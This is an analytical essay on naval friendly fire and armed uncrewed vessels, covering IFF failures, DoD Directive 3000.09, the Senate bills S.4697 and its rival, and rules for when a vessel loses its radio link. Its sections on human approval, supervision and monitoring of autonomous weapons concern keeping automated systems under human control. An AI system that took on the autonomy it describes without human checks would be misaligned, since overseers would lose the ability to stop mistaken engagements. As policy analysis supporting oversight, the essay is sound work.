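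Fixing this software will not end such mistakes. During the 2026 campaign against Iran, friendly fire destroyed three American F-15E fighters, and a commentator in JED's *From Iran to the Pacific, US Spectrum Gaps Are Coming Into Focus* (2026) suspected that IFF had failed there too. That was an early guess rather than an inquiry's finding. Still, it is safer to design for further identification failures than to assume that the latest repair will prevent them.

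### The Hessen and the drone

In February 2024, ten months before the Gettysburg's mistake, the German frigate Hessen fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Red Sea. The missiles never reached the drone because the frigate's radar system malfunctioned, according to Business Insider.

The crew misidentified a friendly drone, which survived because the equipment that should have guided the missiles to it then broke down. If the drone had been a Houthi missile, the same malfunction might have left the ship badly damaged. A miss therefore deserves as full an inquiry as a hit, even when, as here, it leaves no deaths or wreckage to explain.

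Uncrewed aircraft also have no pilot aboard to see a missile launch and call for a halt, a warning that the Gettysburg's crew at least had the chance to hear. A drone's operator may be far away, on a different radio network, and may know only that the video feed has stopped.

### Narrowing permission when identification fails

A ship's permission to fire should depend on how well it can currently recognize friendly forces. Shukla similarly argues that commanders can let subordinates act unless someone objects when a group's systems work, but that known faults in IFF and data links call for tighter control. On the Gettysburg, the rules for firing did not change as the evidence they relied on got worse.

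The computer first has to detect the failure. It could, for example, query a friendly aircraft whose position is certain, such as the Hawkeye, every few seconds. If one known friend stops replying, the fault is probably in either the ship's equipment or that aircraft's transponder. If two stop replying at the same time, the fault is almost certainly aboard the ship. The computer should then stop displaying "no reply" for new contacts and instead display "IFF not working" with the time of the failure.

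That notice should appear beside the firing key, where the captain will see it before giving consent. It should stay there through a change of watch until someone confirms the repair, and it should also go automatically to the admiral's staff. The Gettysburg's new watch would then have known about the fault even if the outgoing watch forgot to mention it.

While the fault lasts, the system could require one more piece of evidence before firing, from a source that does not depend on IFF. A call to the carrier to ask whether any aircraft are still out would be enough. During a 15-second call, the jets off Yemen would have come about 2.3 kilometres closer.

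The objection is that a missile could reach the ship in those 15 seconds. Fortune (2024) noted on the day of the shootdown that Houthi attacks had at times left sailors only seconds to decide, and sailors died aboard USS Stark when it did not fire on an attacker. Eyer writes that when a group is under attack, as this one was, its ships must shoot down anything "not positively identified as friendly". An extra step also fails if the radio is busy or nobody answers.

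How strong this objection is depends on the time available. Let p be the chance that a contact is a missile, w the chance that waiting for a check would let a real missile through, H the deaths if it hits the ship, and F the deaths from shooting down a friend. Counting only lives, and assuming that the check settles the question, the captain should fire at once if

p × w × H > (1 − p) × F

Suppose H is 37 deaths, the toll on the Stark, and F is two, the crew of a Super Hornet. If there is no time to check, w is 1, and firing is the better choice whenever p, the chance that the contact is a missile, is more than about 5 per cent. If a check would raise the danger by only one chance in a hundred, w is 0.01, and firing is better only when p exceeds 84 per cent. A rule to shoot at anything unidentified is therefore defensible in the last seconds but a bad one when the contact is still several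 minutes away.

Permission to fire should be narrowed according to a contact's height, speed and distance, rather than withdrawn entirely. The crew could keep full freedom to fire at something skimming the sea at 300 metres a second, but need a second piece of evidence for a slower contact at 2,000 feet. If that evidence had not arrived by the time the contact reached a set distance, the requirement would lapse and the captain could fire. The ship would still be somewhat less safe, because a real missile might fly higher or slower than expected, and commanders would have to set the distance with that in mind.

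On a ship whose IFF fails eleven times a day, permission to fire would repeatedly narrow and widen, and a tired crew would soon look for a way to switch the feature off. It would be better to make another ship the air defence commander until the first ship's IFF is repaired. The admiral could do that only if he or she knew about the failures, which is a good reason to have the computer report them without waiting for the crew.

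## Armed uncrewed vessels and the US rule on human judgment

An uncrewed vessel has nobody aboard who could shout a warning, as anyone in USS Gettysburg's combat information center could have done before the ship fired its second missile. If a person approves the vessel's shots, they do so remotely over a radio link. Companies and navies have nevertheless begun to test weapons on such vessels. The main US rule that applies to them, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires human judgment over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each shot.

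### Safeguards without a crew

Physical safeguards are the least affected by removing the crew. A firing cutout still breaks the circuit when the gun points at its own vessel, and an interlock still blocks a launch through a closed hatch. Removing the crew also eliminates the risk that a round firing late will kill the gun crew.

Switches that somebody has to set by hand are harder to keep on an uncrewed vessel. On the Mark 41 launcher, a sailor walks in and enables each canister, and an officer turns a key. Technicians could set those switches in port, but an uncrewed vessel would then spend the whole voyage with fewer barriers against a false command. A motor could instead move each switch on a radio order. The switch would still physically open the circuit, but if the computer that orders the launch also relays the order to the switch, one fault could both move the switch and order the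 launch. A separate receiver wired only to the switch would keep it independent of that computer.

An uncrewed vessel has nobody aboard to make informal checks, such as a checksight observer to look along the barrel or a sailor to call "Silence". Cameras replace some of these checks, but only for what the link can carry and the operator happens to look at. US Navy Regulations make the captain responsible for every shot, and there is no captain aboard either, so a navy has to decide which officer on shore or on another ship takes the captain's place.

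### A fast boat that fires after a person approves

In November 2026 Naval Today reported a demonstration by the British arms company BAE Systems. The company had fitted its Nautomate control system to a 14-metre fast boat from an Omani builder, which can reach 60 knots and was not designed to operate autonomously. In one scenario the boat autonomously patrolled an area, identified a vessel acting as a threat and chased it. In the other, a human operator identified a target as a threat and authorized the engagement. The software then aimed a remotely operated weapon station and hit the target from about a kilometre away. According to BAE, the weapon was permitted to fire only at that target.

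BAE says that a former Royal Marine operating the weapon by hand had to get within about 500 metres for similar results, and that the software also used less ammunition. These are the company's figures for its own product, and the comparison involves only one marksman. If they are accurate, better aim would improve safety because fewer rounds would miss the target and risk hitting something else, but it wouldn't help if the operator had chosen the wrong boat.

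Naval Today's report does not specify where the operator was, whether anyone was aboard, what the operator could see, how long the approval lasted, or what the boat would have done if the link had failed after the approval. At 60 knots the boat covers about 31 metres a second, so ten seconds after an approval it could be 300 metres from where it was, with something different behind the target.

The software searched, identified and chased in the first scenario, and aimed and fired in the second, which together make up every step of an autonomous engagement. If one boat can do all of this, removing the person would presumably take only a change of software or settings, so human approval would depend on people continuing to require it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a similar case in the air. The Altius drone, made by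 the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive says an operator must still decide whether it attacks.

BAE prepared its boat within a few days. In October 2026, off California, an American and a British company paired an uncrewed boat with underwater vehicles and had them working together within 48 hours. The boat then launched several of the vehicles in simulated attacks on ships beyond the horizon, according to MarineLink's *SubSea Craft, NSI Demonstrate Autonomous Systems in Maritime Exercise* (2026). That speed is useful to a navy, but it leaves far too little time for the kind of weapon safety review the US Navy requires when a gun goes onto a new type of ship.

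The US Navy has deployed an uncrewed vessel with the strike group of the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt. What such a vessel may do without a person's approval depends on its weapons, if it has any, and on how the directive classifies them.

### Who selects the target

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The current public text, Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". It does define three kinds of weapon:

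- An **autonomous** weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An **operator-supervised autonomous** weapon can do the same, but its design lets operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
- A **semi-autonomous** weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

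The US rule classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator selects its targets, even if a computer does nearly everything else. The computer can find and track possible targets, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot. A homing missile counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that its seeker will find only the target they chose.

A "specific target group" can be a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, but not a general class, such as one model of aircraft. An operator therefore selects targets by approving an attack on four boats on the screen, but not by approving an attack on any fast boat in the area. By this test, BAE's boat was semi-autonomous when it fired. An Aegis ship in Auto-Special fires at whatever fits a description, so it is using an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

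When targets move, it becomes less clear whether the operator or the software is selecting them. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier, but which has scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for the tanks one by one. The problem could be worse at sea, because a flotilla that scatters may end up among fishing boats. The software would then have to work out which boats the operator had meant, which looks very much like selecting targets.

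### Testing, limits and the duty to stop or ask

The directive requires realistic testing of all the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons it covers. The tests must include an adversary who adapts, and testers must look for unanticipated behaviour. After a software change, they must check that the safety features still work. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for new tests. That last duty, if applied strictly, would have covered a ship whose IFF was failing eleven times a day.

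Operators' screens must clearly show the system's state, which actions a person has to take, and which the system will take by itself. In 2003, the Patriot operator lacked this information and made a battery ready, which caused it to fire at a friendly jet.

The directive also requires a weapon to finish each engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop the engagement or get operator input before continuing. An uncrewed vessel that has lost its communications link cannot get that input, so it must stop the engagement.

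But this duty to stop or ask applies only when the weapon cannot stay within its limits. The rule does not require a vessel that has lost contact to do either while it is still inside its assigned area and time. The 2023 text mentions lost contact only indirectly, by listing "communications degradation" among the causes of failure. Designers must minimize the probability and consequences of failures, which the directive explains as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels rather than preventing all firing.

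### Senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and again before the military uses it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

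Several kinds of weapon are exempt, and two exemptions matter most at sea. The first covers operator-supervised weapons for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on installations and vessels with people aboard. It includes networked defence, in which the weapon is not on the vessel it protects. The second covers operator-supervised weapons for "defending operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels".

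| Use | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| A boat like BAE's that fires only at a target an operator has chosen | No, if nobody intends it to have an autonomous mode |
| Phalanx or Aegis in automatic, defending its own crewed ship against a sudden or massed attack | No |
| A supervised weapon on an uncrewed vessel that defends the vessel itself | No |
| Supervised missiles on an uncrewed vessel that defend a nearby carrier against such an attack | Probably not, as networked defence |
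| An uncrewed vessel that finds and attacks enemy ships by itself | Yes |
| An unarmed uncrewed vessel | The directive does not apply |

An uncrewed vessel in a carrier group could fall into any of the last four rows, depending on its equipment and orders. If the Navy added missiles to an unarmed vessel, the directive would begin to apply.

The exemption for crewed ships requires that the weapon be used for local defence and that the attack be sudden or overwhelming. The exemption for uncrewed vessels includes neither condition. Read literally, the exemptions give more freedom to a weapon that protects a machine than to one that protects sailors, even though protecting sailors' lives is the best reason for letting a weapon fire automatically. Officials may read the second exemption more narrowly in practice, but an update should add the missing conditions.

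Both exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. This protects people less than it seems to, because an aircraft or a boat can have people inside. The exemptions also cover the kinds of weapon that fired several of the mistaken shots described in earlier sections, including the Phalanx on USS Jarrett and the Patriot batteries of 2003. The exemptions waive only the two rounds of approval by senior officials, so exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's rules on testing, screens and legal review.

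### Why the directive does not require a person in the loop

Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's policy on emerging capabilities when the 2023 directive came out, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. An autonomous weapon may enter service if it meets the directive's standards and passes its procedure. Under the directive, a commander can exercise judgment by choosing where, when and against what to activate a weapon, which may substitute for approving each shot.

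The vagueness of "appropriate" is deliberate. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates. They have a point, since a sensible rule for a missile 31 seconds away would be reckless for a slow boat ten miles off. But a breach is hard to prove when the standard changes with the circumstances. Human Rights Watch (2023), which had wanted much firmer limits, called the new text an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

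Horowitz also said the directive does not cover science and technology work, which Breaking Defense describes as laboratory research, early prototypes and field experiments. Senior review comes only before formal development, which for smaller programmes starts after the preliminary design review. An experimental boat could therefore fire live rounds before any of the senior officials had examined it.

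Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but notes that the Pentagon has not said so directly. It also mentions Whiplash, a project to build autonomous armed jet skis that could eventually become such weapons.

### The push for speed in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved but did not publish a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to attack. A Bloomberg reporter saw the document. According to the story, which NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a chapter on the future predicts a move from people starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". In the report's terms, this would be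 a move from a person in the loop to a person on the loop, and perhaps to no person at all.

The same document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. The chapter is a forecast and does not authorize any weapon. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That statement and the chapter could both be true, since the Pentagon was describing the present, not the possible future in the chapter.

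On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which orders faster adoption of AI in defence and intelligence. It gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review of the directive every year, a much faster pace than before, since the directive's first public text lasted more than ten years. The memorandum calls for AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct a system. It also calls for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but does not specify which barriers are unnecessary.

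A week later Senator Ruben Gallego sent the defence secretary six questions (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). The first asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons, or AI that recommends targets, from causing friendly fire. He also asked what the Pentagon was doing about adversaries who might trick such weapons into hitting friendly forces or civilians, and whether allies knew when autonomous weapons crossed their territory. Friendly fire was the right place to begin, because the Gettysburg's equipment had misled its crew without any enemy interference.

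The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December the Pentagon appeared not to have published an updated directive, and there was no public report of one. It may have issued one privately, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Otherwise the 2023 text still applies.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. The command is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to a memorandum of 30 November (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If it takes over armed vessels, it will have to decide who is responsible for a shot fired from a vessel without a captain, and it would be much better to settle that before the vessels arrive.

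### Who checks the AI

Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI, so its force depends partly on how well the Pentagon carries out that plan. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence* in October 2026. Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan, 29 were unfinished by April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division responsible had filled three of its ten posts, and the council that shares solutions among the services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

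The auditors also surveyed officials from ten projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The principles are also nonbinding guidance. But the directive itself requires monitoring of weapons in service, and an uncrewed vessel has no sailors aboard to notice when equipment starts working incorrectly.

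The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to fill the gaps but had not carried them out by 22 October. Officials had told the auditors that their office was unlikely to fill the vacant posts while it was reorganizing.

### Two Senate bills

The directive is an internal rule that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive, but Congress could make some of it law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put a section on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill in June 2026. The section keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds detail. Operators would need a way to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record why it chose a target.

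The committee also wants a central record of failures and near misses. This could be the most useful provision, since nobody has published how often automatic weapons run without incident. Near misses, such as the German frigate Hessen's shot at an American drone, are also easy to forget. But the draft would give important testing duties to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

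Senator Adam Schiff's rival bill, S.4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), is stricter. It would name an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements, who must exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force. The phrase "class of engagements" could allow the commander to authorize force in advance, as on Aegis ships. The bill defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer in the weapon's chain of command, who could be an admiral a thousand miles away who knows little about what the vessel's cameras show. An officer who has the relevant evidence would be a better choice.

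The bill, S.4697, keeps both exemptions for defending vessels but tightens a third, for semi-autonomous weapons. The directive exempts such a weapon from senior review if nobody intends it to have an autonomous mode. The bill requires it to be "without capability to function as an autonomous weapon system". A boat like BAE's, whose software can search, chase, aim and fire, might well fail that test even if its owner promised always to ask a person before firing. The change is sensible because intentions can change quickly in wartime.

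S.4697 would also restore senior review for weapons that defend crewed ships and installations if the area they can hit includes a dense population or essential civilian infrastructure. It adds no such condition for uncrewed vessels, an oddity it shares with the directive. Its rules also cover only weapons that use AI, so they may not apply to an automatic gun that runs on older, conventional software, although such a gun can shoot at the wrong aircraft just as easily.

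### Britain and the United Nations

British policy is similarly flexible. A 2022 Ministry of Defence statement calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which can include limits that people set beforehand. The ministry has since appointed senior officers for responsible AI, who published *Laying the Groundwork* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2025). *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress* (Allison, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the ministry and the Defence Maritime Regulator were still working out how to regulate and classify these vessels. Both Britain and the United States decide the amount of human control case by case, but the American directive publicly specifies who must review a weapon and which weapons are exempt.

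Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, under a convention on conventional weapons that works by consensus. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, calls weapons that kill without human control "morally repugnant" and wanted a binding treaty by 2026. In July 2026 Just Security reported modest progress on a draft text but no agreement, partly because governments still define these weapons differently. A treaty by the end of the year looked very unlikely after the United States refused fixed thresholds for human control at the March session, so warships will continue to operate under national rules.

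### Should a person have to approve every shot?

Supporters of a fixed rule can point out that it is easy to understand and check. Investigators can use a log to see whether an operator approved a target, but they may disagree about whether the operator used "appropriate judgment". A fixed rule also identifies who is responsible. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes the more practical argument that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

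Controlling a weapon over a radio link adds another reason to require human approval before it fires, though this reason applies much less on a crewed ship. If the weapon fires unless an operator objects, a lost objection has the same effect as no objection, and the operator may never know whether the order to stop arrived. When approval is required, a lost message means the weapon doesn't fire, so the usual failure of a radio link is safe, at least for anyone in the line of fire.

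The strongest objection to requiring a remote operator's approval is that there may not be enough time for it. A very fast missile leaves about half a minute to respond, and the operator first has to receive the picture and make sense of it. The problem is worse when one person supervises several vessels, and Anduril advertises teams of drones under "a single human operator". If one person supervises ten vessels that all need approval at once, and each decision takes 30 seconds, the operator won't look at the last vessel's screen for four and a half minutes. A navy that requires approval would have to limit how many vessels one person supervises, which removes some of the savings that make such vessels attractive.

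An operator can also approve an action without understanding it well enough to judge it. The Saratoga's officer approved "arm and tune" without knowing what it meant, and a remote operator who sees only a label and a grainy picture has little basis for refusing. A rule that requires only a button press would be satisfied in either case. Under S.4697, tests "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation. They should be required to, because otherwise nobody knows whether an operator's approval reflects any judgment.

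These objections are strong against a rule for every weapon on every ship but weaker against a rule for uncrewed vessels that attack. An attacker chooses when to begin and can usually wait for an answer. The time argument concerns defence, and the case for automatic defence depends on who would die without it.

The formula from the Gettysburg case weighs the deaths from a successful attack against those from a mistaken shot. A successful attack on an uncrewed vessel kills nobody aboard, so by that formula the vessel should never fire to save itself while any doubt remains.

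A navy will also count the cost of the vessel. Suppose it would spend $10 million to save a life and the vessel cost $50 million. Losing the vessel would then count as much as five deaths. The table uses the formula to show the certainty required before firing, for the vessel and for a crewed ship with 37 lives at stake, if there were no time to check.

| If the contact is harmless, it is | Uncrewed vessel | Ship with 37 lives at stake |
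|---|---|---|
| A fishing boat with four people aboard | 44 per cent | 10 per cent |
| An airliner with 290 people aboard | 98 per cent | 89 per cent |

An uncrewed vessel should wait for much better evidence than a crewed ship before it fires, although the directive's wording suggests the reverse. The exception is a vessel whose missiles protect a carrier, because the lives of everyone aboard the carrier are then also at stake. Its automatic modes should be treated like those of a crewed escort, as long as it can tell an attack on the carrier from an attack on itself.

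### When the link fails

The link to an uncrewed vessel can fail because of weather, a broken aerial or deliberate jamming, and the vessel's systems may be unable to identify the cause. Designers have to decide beforehand what the vessel may still do if it loses the link.

| A cut-off vessel may | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at nothing | It cannot hit the wrong target | An enemy can disarm it by jamming |
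| Finish an attack that a person has approved | A person has judged the target | The facts may have changed since |
| Also defend itself against new attackers | It may survive | Nobody can stop a mistaken shot |
| Go on finding and attacking new targets | Jamming gains the enemy little | No person judges any later target |

S.4697 would allow the first two and forbid the others. An uncrewed platform with a lost or poor link could not select and engage a target unless an authorized operator had already selected it. The bill's exemptions for defensive weapons apply only to its senior review, so a vessel that had lost contact could not fire even on an attacker unless an operator had already selected that attacker.

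The 2023 directive has no such rule, but its definitions may partly have the same effect. A weapon is exempt from review as "operator-supervised" only if its design lets operators intervene before unacceptable damage occurs. If the Navy expects an enemy to jam the link in the first hour of a war, operators will not be able to intervene when it matters. Reviewers could then reasonably treat the weapon as autonomous, and it would need senior approval. The Pentagon could settle how to classify such weapons with one sentence in the updated directive.

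Jamming is a serious argument against making a vessel stop firing when it loses its link. An enemy who knows the vessels do this could easily defeat a whole squadron by jamming it, and could also board and capture the vessels. But a vessel that stops firing when jammed does not endanger anyone else nearby. One that switched to full autonomy would be most dangerous when nobody could stop it, and an enemy could deliberately trigger the switch near a busy shipping lane or a friendly ship.

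The vessel also needs limits on how it finishes an approved attack. Each approval should cover only one target and expire quickly, perhaps within seconds for a gun on a fast boat. If the vessel loses track of the target, even briefly, the approval should lapse, because it may then pick up a different boat. The directive's rule on time and area supports limits like these but leaves each programme to set the figures.

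A compromise between S.4697 and full freedom to fire in self-defence would depend on what is approaching. An object skimming the sea at 300 metres a second is very unlikely to have anyone aboard, so a vessel that has lost communications could shoot at it at close range with little danger to bystanders. The vessel would still need a no-fire sector around each friendly ship's last known position, and that sector would have to grow the longer communications were lost, because the ships keep moving. Against boats and slower aircraft, which usually carry people, the vessel should hold fire and move away.

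The vessel should also record what it detected and why it fired, and send the record as soon as contact returns. After the Vincennes shot down an airliner, investigators could compare the ship's data with what the crew remembered. An uncrewed vessel that has lost contact has no witnesses. If it sinks before it reconnects, the record will be lost unless it is in a container that floats free.
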